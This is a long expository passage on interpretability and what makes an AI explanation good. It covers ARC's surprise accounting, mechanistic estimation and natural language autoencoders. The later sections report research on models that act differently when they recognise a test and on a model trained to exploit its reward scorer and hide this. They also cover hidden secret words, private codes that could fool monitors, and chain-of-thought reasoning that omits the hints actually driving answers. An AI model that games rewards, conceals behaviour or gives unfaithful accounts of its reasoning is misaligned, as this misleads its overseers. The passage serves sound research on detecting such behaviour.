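Boge and Mosig describe a similar test in medical imaging. Schuhmacher and colleagues trained a network to recognise images of tissue that contained tumours, and used a map of its activations to show which regions had influenced its decision. The obvious explanation was that the network had found the cancerous regions, but it might have been reacting to something else, such as bright pixels. Looking at the same images again couldn't settle this, so the researchers stained the tissue itself to reveal the tumour. The result was consistent with the activation map.

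An explanation's agreement with known facts is weaker evidence when those facts helped shape the explanation. Another network predicted a genetic subtype of cancer, and its heatmaps highlighted mucus-filled regions, which doctors already associated with that subtype. Boge and Mosig observe that the researchers needed this knowledge to interpret the heatmaps, so the agreement couldn't serve as an independent test.

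This demand means asking richer questions, each chosen because the rival explanations predict different answers to it. It works well for two or three known rivals. With thousands of candidates, a single test may rule out many but still leave more than one, and it can't distinguish between them if they all predict the same result. Boge and Mosig can accept this because they treat confirmation as gradual. An explanation that has passed several hard tests deserves more confidence, even if others remain.

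### When several explanations will do

Pragmatists doubt that explanations have to be unique. As Méloux and colleagues present the view, an explanation is good enough if it helps people predict a system, control it or make better decisions, and several incompatible explanations may do this equally well. In physics, for example, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics describe the world in terms of different basic quantities but make identical predictions, so engineers can use either without deciding which is true.

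The reply has already come up in a dispute over distributed alignment search, a method that fits a map between an algorithm and a network's activations. Makelov and colleagues objected that the method's interventions could activate dormant pathways and so misrepresent how the network normally works. Wu and colleagues answered in part that the resulting explanations still allowed people to predict and manipulate the network. The two sides were partly judging the method by different goals, which is easier to see once both state them.

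A useful explanation still has to pass the other checks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts much of the pragmatic view but notes that a test of usefulness can also give false positives. For example, if a probe helps someone sort film reviews, a probe on a random network might help just as much.

Mukundan and colleagues offer a test for when the pragmatic reply succeeds. They ask whether the proposed action would be justified under every possibility the evidence leaves open. If it would, nobody needs to know which possibility is true. In the epidemic, both 2,000 and 10,000 infections might justify handing out masks, while only the larger number might justify closing schools.

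The two-unit network passes this test for predicting refusals but fails it for changing them. If the compliance officer only wants to predict which applicants the network will refuse, {A} and {B} give the same correct answers, so she can use either. But if she decides that the bank should stop penalising young accounts, someone who believes {A} will remove unit A and someone who believes {B} will remove unit B, and in both cases the network will go on refusing the same people.

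## Explaining why this particular system behaves as it does

The compliance officer who wants to end the penalty on young accounts needs to know how her bank's network produces it, and even a perfect description of the network's outputs wouldn't tell her that. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) works on the theory of AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, a June 2024 post by Jacob Hilton, proposes a way to score explanations of a particular system. An explanation scores well if it points out structure in the system that makes the system's behaviour less surprising.

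### A circuit that always outputs TRUE

Hilton's example is a *Boolean circuit*, a network of logic gates whose wires carry only TRUE or FALSE. An AND gate outputs TRUE if both its inputs are TRUE, an OR gate outputs TRUE if at least one is, and a NOT gate reverses its input. The circuit has eight inputs, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible combinations. The top half passes the inputs through seven AND and OR gates in three layers, with NOT gates on some of the wires. The bottom half passes the same inputs through another seven gates, and a final gate combines the two halves. The arrangement looks random, but the output is TRUE for all 256 combinations.

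The shortest hypothesis that fits these observations is "always TRUE". It makes no errors, but it doesn't explain why this particular arrangement of gates never outputs FALSE. It would apply equally well to a wire fixed at TRUE, or to any other circuit that always outputs TRUE.

Statisticians have a rule that selects exactly this hypothesis. *Minimum description length* (MDL) tells them to choose the hypothesis H that gives the data D the shortest total description:

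L(H) + L(D | H)

L(H) is the number of bits needed to write down the hypothesis, and L(D | H) is the number needed to write down the data for someone who already knows the hypothesis. If the data are the 256 combinations with their outputs, MDL selects a circuit that ignores its inputs and always outputs TRUE. If the answer must be made of gates, MDL selects something like "x₁ OR NOT x₁", where x₁ is the first input.

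Hilton points out that MDL chooses a model for a dataset, whereas he wants to explain a model he has already been given. Replacing the circuit with a simpler one that behaves identically leaves the original circuit unexplained. The bank's data scientist made a similar substitution by fitting a two-condition rule to the network's decisions, and that rule didn't even match all of them.

### Surprise accounting

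Hilton calls his alternative *surprise accounting*. It measures surprise in bits, where an event of probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits. A coin that lands heads carries one bit, ten heads in a row carry ten, and something certain to happen carries none. An explanation's score is the sum of two amounts, and lower is better:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

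The surprise of the explanation is the number of facts about the circuit that had to turn out a certain way for the explanation to be right. The surprise given the explanation is how unlikely the behaviour still looks to someone who knows those facts.

With no explanation, each of the 256 outputs could as easily have been FALSE, so the behaviour is as surprising as 256 heads in a row. The total is 0 bits for the explanation plus 256 bits for the behaviour, or 256 bits. The statement "always TRUE" doesn't lower this total. It leaves nothing surprising about the behaviour, but the statement itself had to be right on 256 separate inputs, so the sum becomes 256 + 0.

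A first real explanation is that the last gate is an OR gate. Of the four combinations of TRUE and FALSE that can reach an OR gate, three produce TRUE, so each output now has a probability of 0.75 instead of 0.5. Noticing that the gate is OR and not AND costs one bit:

1 + 256 × log₂(1/0.75) ≈ 1 + 106.25 = 107.25 bits

One observation removed almost 150 bits, but it proves nothing, because a circuit that ends in an OR gate could still output FALSE a quarter of the time.

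The NOT gates also follow a pattern. Each wire into a gate in the top half has a counterpart in the bottom half, and the two wires into the last gate form another pair, making 15 pairs in all. In the eight pairs nearest the inputs, exactly one wire has a NOT gate. In the other seven, either both wires have one or neither does. So where the top half receives x₁, the bottom half receives its opposite, and the two signals have a correlation of −1.

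How much of that correlation survives a pair of gates depends on their types. If one gate is AND and the other OR, the two outputs are still exact opposites. If both are of the same type, the correlation disappears on average. Someone who hasn't yet looked at the types has to treat these cases as equally likely, so the correlation halves with every layer, from −1 to −0.5 to −0.25 to −0.125 at the last gate. Two signals that are each TRUE half the time and have correlation ρ are both FALSE with probability (1 + ρ)/4. The OR gate therefore outputs TRUE with probability 1 − 0.875/4 = 0.78125. The 15 pairs cost 15 bits on top of the one bit for the OR gate:

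16 + 256 × log₂(1/0.78125) ≈ 16 + 91.17 = 107.17 bits

The 15 extra bits achieve a reduction of barely more than 15, so the NOT gates seem hardly worth mentioning. They become useful once someone notices that each AND gate in the top half matches an OR gate in the bottom half, and vice versa. There are seven such pairs, which require seven more bits.

De Morgan's laws, two basic rules of logic, now settle the matter. One of them states that NOT (p AND q) is the same as (NOT p) OR (NOT q). If an applicant does not have both a low debt ratio and old accounts, then either the debt ratio isn't low or the accounts aren't old. Applied to each pair of gates in turn, the laws show that the bottom half always outputs the opposite of the top half. The last gate therefore computes "P or not P", which is TRUE whatever P is:

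23 + 256 × log₂(1/1) = 23 + 0 = 23 bits

| What the explanation points out | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise given the explanation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The explanation in the last row is complete because its length matches how Hilton made the circuit, not just because it leaves zero surprise, which "always TRUE" does as well. Hilton chose the gates of the top half at random, copied that half, negated the copy with De Morgan's laws and joined the two with an OR gate. Once the top half existed, this recipe settled 23 either-or choices: seven gates and 14 possible NOT gates in the copy, one choice about the pair of wires into the last gate, and the last gate itself. A shorter explanation would need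 another pattern, and there shouldn't be one, except by chance, because the top half was random.

Hilton turns this into a general test. If an explanation's total surprise equals the amount of selection that went into producing the behaviour, there is no reason to expect a better explanation. The test also covers systems with little structure to find, such as a network that has memorised a list of facts. A lookup table may be the best explanation of that network's answers. It is good enough unless another explanation has a lower total surprise, such as an account of how the network generalises from one fact to another.

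### How a heuristic explanation differs from a proof

Unlike the 23-bit explanation, the observation about the last gate is not a proof, but it still explained much of the behavior. ARC calls this looser kind of reasoning a *heuristic explanation*. One assumes by default that a system has no structure, then makes the best guess possible from whatever structure someone has pointed out. For instance, to estimate how often 0 occurs among the decimal digits of π, one treats the digits as random and guesses one in ten, then revises the guess if anybody finds a pattern.

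Researchers who study circuits in neural networks already reason this way. Suppose they find strong connections from one neuron that detects curves in images to a later one, and conclude that the first drives the second. To prove this, they would have to rule out that some other neuron cancels the signal. In practice, they assume no such neuron exists until someone finds one.

Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues tested what actual proofs can achieve in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, a study that ARC supported. They trained a small transformer on an algorithmic task until it was highly accurate, then wrote several proofs of a lower bound on its accuracy. The longest proof checks every possible input and gives the tightest bound, the true accuracy. The shortest gives a bound of 0%, which holds for any model. The proofs in between use facts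 about how the network works, and those that use more of its structure give tighter bounds for their length.

The trade-off between a proof's length and the tightness of its bound therefore measures understanding, and it closely parallels surprise accounting. The proof's length corresponds to the surprise of the explanation, and the looseness of its bound corresponds to the surprise that remains. Surprise accounting has the practical advantage of measuring both kinds of surprise in bits, so they can be added.

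Hilton nonetheless considers proofs unworkable for large networks. Parts of a network interact in many small ways that have nothing to do with why it performs well, and a proof must allow for the worst effect each interaction could have. These allowances add up, and in the study the best bound got looser as the proofs got shorter. ARC wrote a heuristic explanation of the same transformer that roughly followed one of the proofs but estimated the small interactions instead of bounding them. Its estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds were.

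That comparison is a little unfair to the proofs, which were never meant to be estimates. A bank that must guarantee an error rate below 5% can rely on a proven bound even if the true rate is far lower, but a heuristic estimate may be wrong because of structure that nobody has found. ARC answers that a thorough enough search for structure makes the conclusion robust. It is hard to say how thorough the search must be, particularly if a developer or an attacker has deliberately hidden the structure.

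### Objections to the score

Surprise accounting looks a lot like the methods it is supposed to improve on. Hilton himself notes that the total is very similar to the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a standard formula for choosing between statistical models:

BIC = k · ln(n) − 2 · ln(L)

Here k is the number of adjustable parameters, n is the number of observations, and L is the probability that the fitted model assigns to the data. A sceptic could say that this only trades fit against complexity, as LIME does.

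Surprise accounting uses similar arithmetic to the BIC, but it doesn't bring back the original problem because it compares different candidates. The BIC compares models of the data, and "always TRUE" wins easily, whereas surprise accounting compares sets of facts about one circuit, and "always TRUE" does no better than stating no facts at all.

Surprise accounting may bring back the problem of ties, though. Citing A and citing B explain equally well, and with the same total surprise, why the bank's two-unit network refuses everyone with young accounts. As with compact proofs, the tie disappears only if the behaviour to be explained includes the approvals too, because surprise accounting rewards a complete explanation only of the behaviour that someone has asked about.

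A more serious objection is that the number of bits depends on the set of possibilities chosen in advance, which Hilton calls a *reference class*. The last gate took one bit because his reference class contained only AND and OR, which he treated as equally likely. With four equally likely types of gate, each of the eight statements about gates would have taken two bits, and the complete explanation would have taken 31 bits instead of 23. Hilton concedes that the choice of reference class is somewhat arbitrary, that this is an obstacle to defining heuristic explanations formally, and that much of the accounting remains informal. He wants to allow explanations that use other reference classes or combine several.

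The ambiguity is tolerable for this circuit because 31 bits is still far below 256. But the two middle explanations differ by less than a tenth of a bit, so a different reference class could easily reverse their order. The choice of reference class could matter much more in a trained network, where no one can list the possible "gates" beforehand.

Hilton knew that the circuit always outputs TRUE because 256 combinations are few enough to check, but someone studying a large network usually doesn't know what it does on every input. He suggests starting from a weaker fact that sampling can establish, such as that the output is TRUE on at least 99% of inputs. The 23-bit explanation is probably still the best one for that weaker fact, and it shows that the output is TRUE on all inputs. An explanation found from a sample can therefore reveal something about inputs nobody sampled, which a good score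 on the sample cannot do by itself.

### Can anyone find such explanations?

A circuit that somebody built by hand contains a pattern that people can find, but gradient descent, the usual training procedure, leaves no such pattern behind. *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, an earlier post from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), identifies the search for explanations as the natural candidate for the main technical risk in ARC's plans.

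It also gives a reason to hope that good explanations can be found. Given a formal definition of a good explanation, a computer can score candidates and search for one that scores well. The search could run alongside training, adjusting the explanation a little whenever training adjusts the network. If the explanation needs no more parameters than the network, this search should take about as long as the training itself.

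The post itself gives a counterexample to the assumption about size. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off according to rules that might take 200 bits to write down. Explaining a regularity in the grid might require describing a particular pattern of 250 cells, which would make the explanation longer than the rules. The post's answer is that such a pattern can matter only if it turns up often when the game runs, and a search that uses as much computation as the game should then find it too. This is plausible for the Game of Life, but the post offers the general claim as a conjecture, without proof.

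Cryptography presents another obstacle. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* explained in June 2026 that most cryptographers believe any program can be scrambled so that nobody could, in a reasonable time, learn more from its code than from its outputs. If a network's weights were scrambled this way, studying the finished weights would be hopeless. ARC plans to watch training and record each piece of structure as it forms. That could work for a company that trains its own network, but an auditor who receives only the finished weights would have to trust the company's record or work without one.

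The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has tested its standard on very small trained networks. Its *AlgZoo*, from January 2026, is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. *AlgZoo* defines *full understanding* as an explanation whose total surprise is at most the number of bits of selection that training applied to the network.

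The smallest network the post analyses has ten parameters, handles lists of two numbers, and makes about one error in 13,000. The researchers rewrote it in an equivalent standard form and found that its output is a weighted difference of the two numbers, with weights that change from region to region. Their explanation used 14 bits for the signs and rough sizes of the parameters, 4 bits for which weight was larger in four of the regions, and about 22 bits for a coincidence in the two remaining regions, where the weights agreed to within one part in 2¹¹ (11 bits per region). The total of 40 bits plausibly matches what training had to do, since the network would have made more mistakes without this near-equality.

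Even a network with 32 parameters, for lists of three numbers, was too complicated to analyse region by region, and the researchers say only that they more or less understand it. They could not understand a network with 432 parameters, which handles lists of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. They found neurons that track the largest number so far, or the largest number with one entry left out, which would count as a respectable circuit in much interpretability research. But this finding drew on the sparse connections of only five of the 16 hidden neurons. Most of the other 11 were more densely connected, and the researchers could not use what they knew to estimate the network's accuracy adequately.

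These results place the current limit of full understanding, in ARC's sense, somewhere between 32 and 432 parameters, while language models have billions. ARC's standard is far stricter than the one most researchers apply, so a partial explanation that fails it isn't necessarily worthless. But the results show that much of a network can remain unexplained after someone has correctly described several of its parts.

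### Competing with random sampling

During 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) reorganised its research around a goal that is easier to measure. The usual way to estimate a network's average output is to run it on many random inputs. ARC's *Competing with sampling*, from November 2025, proposes that someone who understands the network's structure should be able to estimate that average at least as accurately with the same amount of computation.

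Understanding a network's structure can let us estimate the probability of events too rare to sample. Suppose a network causes a catastrophe only if three conditions hold at once, each has a probability of one in a million, and we know from its structure that they are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸. Measuring it by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs, whereas measuring the three conditions separately would take about three million in total.

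An estimate counts only if it is *mechanistic*, meaning that it follows from the structure of the system and does not assume that untried inputs behave like tried ones. Suppose a person tries 100 of the Boolean circuit's 256 input combinations and gets TRUE every time. A sampler would estimate that the circuit outputs TRUE on 100% of inputs. With no information about the structure, a mechanistic estimator counts the 100 observed outputs and half of the other 156 as TRUE, which gives 178/256, or about 70%. Given that the last gate is OR, it counts three quarters of the 156 as TRUE, which gives 217/256, or about 85%. With the complete explanation, it gives 100% before any input is tried.

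The sampler gets the right answer here with much less effort, but infers only that the result has some reason, without finding out what it is. ARC worries about a network that would mislead the sampler because it behaves well on every input someone tries and badly on a handful of others.

ARC calls its conjecture the *matching sampling principle*. In the first version, an estimator G received an explanation e not much longer than the network's weights θ. For an error tolerance ε, G had to come as close to the true average of the network's output M_θ as 1/ε² random samples would, in about the time those samples take. This version had a loophole because e could simply state the average, which would satisfy every measurable requirement without explaining anything, just as "always TRUE" did.

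ARC closed the loophole by splitting the input into a context c and a remainder x. The explanation has to be fixed before anyone draws c at random, and G must then estimate the average output over x for that c:

E_c[ (G(θ, e, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])² ] ≤ ε² · E_c[ Var_x(M_θ(c, x)) ]

E_c and E_x are averages over c and x, and Var_x is the variance over x. For the bank, c might be half of the entries on an application form and x the other half. A single average is no longer enough, and a table with an answer for every possible c would be too long to count as an explanation, so we have to describe how the network turns applications into decisions.

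The principle doesn't require that a person be able to read the explanation. ARC expects explanations to be written in a formal language and to be useful to an algorithm, and they may be as large and incomprehensible as the network itself. An explanation that large would be the same size as the useless copy of the network that Rudin warned about, but a copy wouldn't help anyone calculate an average faster. Whether it should count as an explanation depends on whether explaining something requires somebody to understand it.

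The principle also relies on the word "mechanistic", and *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* acknowledges that ARC has no formal definition of it. The formula measures only accuracy, so only the requirement to be mechanistic separates an explanation from a good prediction. ARC's researchers say they agree well enough on what counts as mechanistic to guide their own work, and the random context makes cheating harder, but an outsider would have little basis for judging a disputed case.

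### Results up to December 2026

The clearest success is with untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies randomly weighted multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), networks in which every unit feeds every unit of the next layer. The method starts from the known distribution of the inputs and approximates the distribution of activations layer by layer up to the output, without running the network on any input. It describes each distribution by its *cumulants*, a series of statistics that starts with averages and covariances and continues with measures of departure from a bell curve.

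For networks 256 units wide, the best versions of the method beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and by 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, they fell behind sampling once they tracked cumulants up to the fourth order. Wu and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions on the units and the target error, their method beats sampling at any fixed depth if the network is wide enough.

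Its advantage was greatest for rare events. Using about as much computation as drawing 5,695 samples, it estimated probabilities of about 1 in 570,000 with a relative error below 30%. Sampling with the same amount of computation would usually produce no such event, and its estimates would be worse than always guessing zero.

Random weights contain no learned structure, so the estimator needed no explanation. The result therefore tests the default assumption in heuristic explanations, that whatever nobody has pointed out behaves as if it were random, more than it tests explanation itself. Hilton (2026), in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, compares the programme to a proof by induction. Random networks are part of the base case, and the step to trained networks, which he expects to be much harder, has not yet been done. When Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small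 network to imitate another, the method worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, perhaps because its guarantees hold only for random weights.

Hilton, Robinson and colleagues (2026) extended the base case in *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*, developing methods that compete with sampling on several random mathematical problems, such as estimating what share of possible assignments satisfies a random logical formula. For trained networks, ARC had reported substantial progress in 2025, but no full solution, on one narrow case, a very wide two-layer network in which only the second layer is trained. By June 2026 it still did not fully understand any non-trivial problem in which someone must identify structure and pass it to an estimator. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* warns that "continued failure will be a huge red flag".

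Depth causes difficulty even in random networks. In 2026 ARC and the contest platform AIcrowd offered prizes for the best estimates of random networks' average outputs, by any method. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the best entries in the first phase, on networks with 32 layers, tended to be variations of sampling. For the second phase, which closed in October, the organisers halved the depth and quadrupled the width to make cumulant-based methods more competitive.

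ARC had also conjectured that mechanistic estimators could always do better than sampling, by a logarithmic factor. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, December 2026) reported that this holds for several kinds of problem, including random logical formulas, but not in general. An internal OpenAI model found a counterexample that disproves the general claim. This does not refute the matching sampling principle, which requires only that a mechanistic estimator do as well as sampling. But ARC can no longer expect that analysing a system's structure will always give better estimates than sampling its behaviour.

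## Explanations that language models write in words

ARC doesn't require an explanation to be readable. An explanation written by a language model is easy to read, but it is hard to find out whether it is true. Suppose the bank replaces its network with a language model that reads each application, makes a decision and sends everyone it refuses a letter accounting for its answer. A second language model, trained to put activations into words, could also describe what happened inside the first one while it read the application.

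### From neuron labels to autoencoders

In 2023, researchers at OpenAI automated the labelling of individual neurons in GPT-2. A language model read the passages on which a neuron was most active and wrote a label for what they had in common. The researchers then scored the label by how well it predicted the neuron's activity on other text. As Šekrst and Geld (2026) recount in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, the researchers acknowledged that this score can't distinguish a label for what the neuron does from one for something correlated with it. In the bank's model, "late payments" might score well for a neuron that responds only to young accounts.

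A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) describes a whole layer's activity at once. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced the method at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The input is the list of activations in one layer at one token (a word or part of a word). Training repeats three steps:

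1. The *verbalizer*, a copy of the model under study, receives the activations in place of one word of a fixed prompt and writes four or five short snippets about them.
2. The *reconstructor*, another copy that stops after the layer in question, reads only those snippets and produces a new list of activations.
3. The training program adjusts both copies so that the new list comes closer to the original.

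If h is the original list and ĥ the reconstructed one, the training minimises

L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

where ‖h − ĥ‖² is the sum of the squared differences. Researchers report the result as the *fraction of variance explained*, FVE = 1 − L/L₀, where L₀ is the error from always guessing the average activations. An FVE of 0.7 means that the error is 30% of L₀.

This is another search for the best-fitting hypothesis. The allowed explanations are short texts, the error is a squared distance, and the only query is what the activations were. Nothing in the formula requires the text to be true, or even to be English. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the FVE went up. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on summaries by another Claude model, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be thinking about at the end of a passage. They also added a penalty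 that kept the verbalizer close to that style. The initial training gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning on the reconstruction error raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

### What the descriptions turned up

Some descriptions led to discoveries. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. In one such conversation, the NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the only plausible cue for it, the word "vodka". This made the researchers suspect faulty training data. They later found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language.

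Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested. They took 50 random tokens from each response and flagged the response if any of the 50 descriptions referred to an evaluation. They flagged more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 the model never said it suspected a test. They also flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing evaluations.

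But the descriptions also contain many invented claims. For a passage on Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a source that the passage never mentions. According to *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, 64% of the Opus 4.6 NLA's claims about a text's theme were plausible, compared with 28% of its claims about named entities and 24% about details. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading the descriptions for recurring themes and checking anything important by another method. Anthropic's public announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), is worded less cautiously and introduces activations as numbers that "encode Claude's thoughts".

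### Identifying an activation without explaining it

In October 2026, Šekrst and Geld published the objection that a reconstruction score doesn't test whether a text explains an activation. The text only has to identify the activation for it to be reconstructed, whereas an explanation has to state what the activation does in the model.

Their example description claims that apologetic words such as "unfortunately" activate an internal state, and that this state represents a decision to break bad news gently. The first claim may be enough for the reconstructor to recover the activations. Someone could delete the second claim, or replace it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, and the score would change only as far as the edit changed the reconstructed activations.

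By contrast, researchers tested an explanation of Claude Haiku 3.5 by intervening on the model. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model seemed to use an internal representation of Texas on the way to "Austin". The researchers replaced that representation with one for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". If the explanation had been wrong, the experiment could have shown it.

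The critique contains no new experiments and draws its evidence from Anthropic's results. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had deleted single claims from descriptions and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims did more damage than deleting false ones, which seems to support the method, but deleting a false claim related to the passage also did more damage than deleting an unrelated false one. Šekrst and Geld infer that the reconstructor responds to how close the words are to the subject, and that deleting true claims does more damage mainly because they are usually the closest. The deleted claims were also all about the input text, so the experiment did not test any claims about what the model was doing.

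They make a similar point about evaluation awareness. The NLA measure fell when the researchers made test prompts more realistic, and it rose when they pushed the model's activations towards awareness. These results show that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and normal use, but that state may not be a belief about being in a test. A state that tracked artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would respond in the same way.

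Their most serious charge is that the advice to check descriptions by other methods is hard to follow in the cases where people most want the tool. Such checks are easy for ordinary behaviour, as the faulty Russian data showed, but nobody has an independent record of the truth about a hidden goal or strategic deception in a deployed model.

### How far the charge holds

A short proof supports the central claim. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, considers what happens if someone changes the meanings of the verbalizer's words. Suppose an NLA for the bank's model describes young accounts as "young accounts". Now exchange the phrases "young accounts" and "late payments" in everything the verbalizer writes, and have the reconstructor exchange them back before it reads. With V for the verbalizer, R for the reconstructor and σ for the exchange, the new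 pair computes

(R ∘ σ⁻¹) ∘ (σ ∘ V) = R ∘ V

The reconstruction and every score based on it are unchanged, but a loan officer who reads the text will now blame late payments. Even the highest reconstruction score therefore cannot guarantee that a reader learns the truth. The proof does not establish whether trained NLAs with higher scores also tend to be more truthful.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes an experiment with a similar outcome. The experimenters trained two NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. One started from ordinary summaries and the other from summaries that Claude had deliberately filled with false statements. After reinforcement learning, the first reached an FVE of 0.70 and the second 0.68, but a Claude model judged only 7.6% of the first NLA's claims plausible and 0.7% of the second's. The first NLA's share had fallen during training from 21%.

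Training does remove some kinds of nonsense. When every starting summary ended by calling for the destruction of Carthage, the sentence vanished from the descriptions within 100 training steps, presumably because a sentence that never varies takes up space without carrying information about the activations. A false statement that varies with the text can carry such information, so training is less likely to remove it. The false starting summaries also tended to quote the last word of the passage correctly, which may account for much of the high FVE.

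The reconstructor seems to rely mostly on the gist of the passage rather than on specific details. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) took descriptions from a released Qwen NLA and made specific claims false, one at a time. Only about 2% of the 1,517 changes noticeably affected the reconstruction. The true share is probably higher, because the test also missed most cases of a topic that was known to be in the activations. The reconstruction survived paraphrasing but collapsed when he masked the content words.

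Denamganaï measured what this means for a reader. For each of 96 conversations, a language model wrote a true one- or two-sentence account and up to eight fluent rivals, each with one or two claims changed. A second language model read the NLA's description and chose the account it supported. The score is the share of rivals that the true account beats, so guessing gives 0.5. Since the wording of the candidates can give the answer away, Denamganaï repeated the test with a description from a different conversation and used that result as a floor:

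gain = (score − floor) / (1 − floor)

With the Qwen descriptions, the judge scored 0.615 against a floor of 0.563, a gain of 0.052 out of a possible 0.437, or about 12%. For Gemma-3-12B, a second open model, the gain was about 25%. A judge that read the conversation itself gained 99.7%. When the wrong candidates were accounts of other conversations, the judge reading the Qwen descriptions scored 0.857. The descriptions were good at showing which conversation an activation came from but poor at showing what was true of it, much as Šekrst and Geld would predict.

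The verbalizer and reconstructor may also develop a private code, in which the reconstructor can decode wording that is false when read as ordinary language. Dingeto found such codes in all five standard training runs on small synthetic tasks. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of them in the Claude NLAs, whose scores fell only slightly when the researchers paraphrased the descriptions or translated them into French. Denamganaï also ran each NLA's descriptions through the other's reconstructor. This made no difference to how well the Qwen descriptions separated true accounts from false ones, but Gemma's own reconstructor did better on some of the Gemma descriptions. Private codes are a real possibility, but they don't explain why both NLAs did badly.

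The best reply to Šekrst and Geld is in Anthropic's original paper, published five months before their critique. An NLA can be used to change a model's activations as well as describe them. In one experiment, Opus 4.6 had to give a random odd number, but its instructions included a line of code that rewarded even ones. It almost always gave an even number. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took the NLA's description, changed "reward" to "penalty", ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activations at a single token. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. The word "reward" corresponded to something that influenced the answer, which a summary of the prompt would not have shown.

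Šekrst and Geld accept the result but interpret it more narrowly. The state influences the choice, but it might be a belief about rewards, a representation of the instructions or a disposition towards certain outputs, and any of these could respond in the same way. The experiment was also fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

Other favourable evidence comes from models trained to hide a behaviour. Anthropic gave automated auditors a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit flaws in the program that scores its answers, and to conceal this. With an NLA, the auditors could trace the behaviour to its root cause without seeing the training data, which they had not managed reliably with earlier tools. However, the verbalizer started as a copy of the same altered model, so it may have described the behaviour from its own memory instead of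 reading it from the activations. This hardly matters to an auditor, but it weakens the evidence that the descriptions are accurate.

Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, studied models that conceal a secret word. They fed an NLA the difference between such a model's activations and those of the original model, and recovered the word in most cases. Training the NLA on such differences improved the results, even for models left out of that training. An NLA can therefore recover a specific fact, and not only the gist, when its input isolates what has changed.

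The criticism therefore applies to the reconstruction score, but only partly to the method. An NLA can help someone who asks what a model might be representing at a certain point and can test the answer, but it can't establish by itself why the model acted. Šekrst and Geld propose a test that uses the reconstructor. Researchers edit the claim about what a state does, and if the reconstruction changes, they add the difference to the model's activations and check whether its behaviour changes as the claim predicts. Šekrst and Geld also recommend reporting identifying and explanatory claims separately, along with the rate of false statements among claims that people can check.

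Describing each activation takes about 500 tokens, so an auditor would have to choose where to look first. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens.

### Does a model's own account match what drove its answer?

The bank's letter raises the same problem, although it doesn't involve activations. The letter might cite two late payments, a believable reason to refuse a loan. Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg distinguished in 2020 between *plausible* explanations, which convince people, and *faithful* ones, which reflect how the model reached its answer, and a letter can be either one without being the other.

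Much of the research concerns *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. One test cuts this reasoning short or inserts mistakes into it. Šekrst and Geld cite a 2023 study by Lanham and colleagues in which the answer often stayed the same, which suggests that it didn't depend on the written steps. This isn't conclusive, because the model might have a second way to reach the same answer that its written reasoning would have produced. Similarly, removing unit A from the bank's old two-unit network changed nothing because unit B was enough.

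A better test introduces a known cause and checks whether the model's explanation mentions it. Experimenters ask a multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option D. If the model picks D only when the hint is included, the hint caused that answer, and a faithful explanation should mention it. Studies by Turpin and colleagues in 2023 and Chen and colleagues in 2025 found that models act on such hints even when their written reasoning never mentions them.

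Denamganaï adapted this design to test whether an NLA could fill the gap. Qwen2.5-7B answered questions with a single letter and no reasoning. A hint towards a wrong option made the model choose that option 15 to 35 percentage points more often, depending on the type of hint and the set of questions. Denamganaï paired each case in which a hint changed the answer with a control in which the same hint pointed to the answer the model would have given anyway. The two conversations look alike, so only the run without the hint shows which is which.

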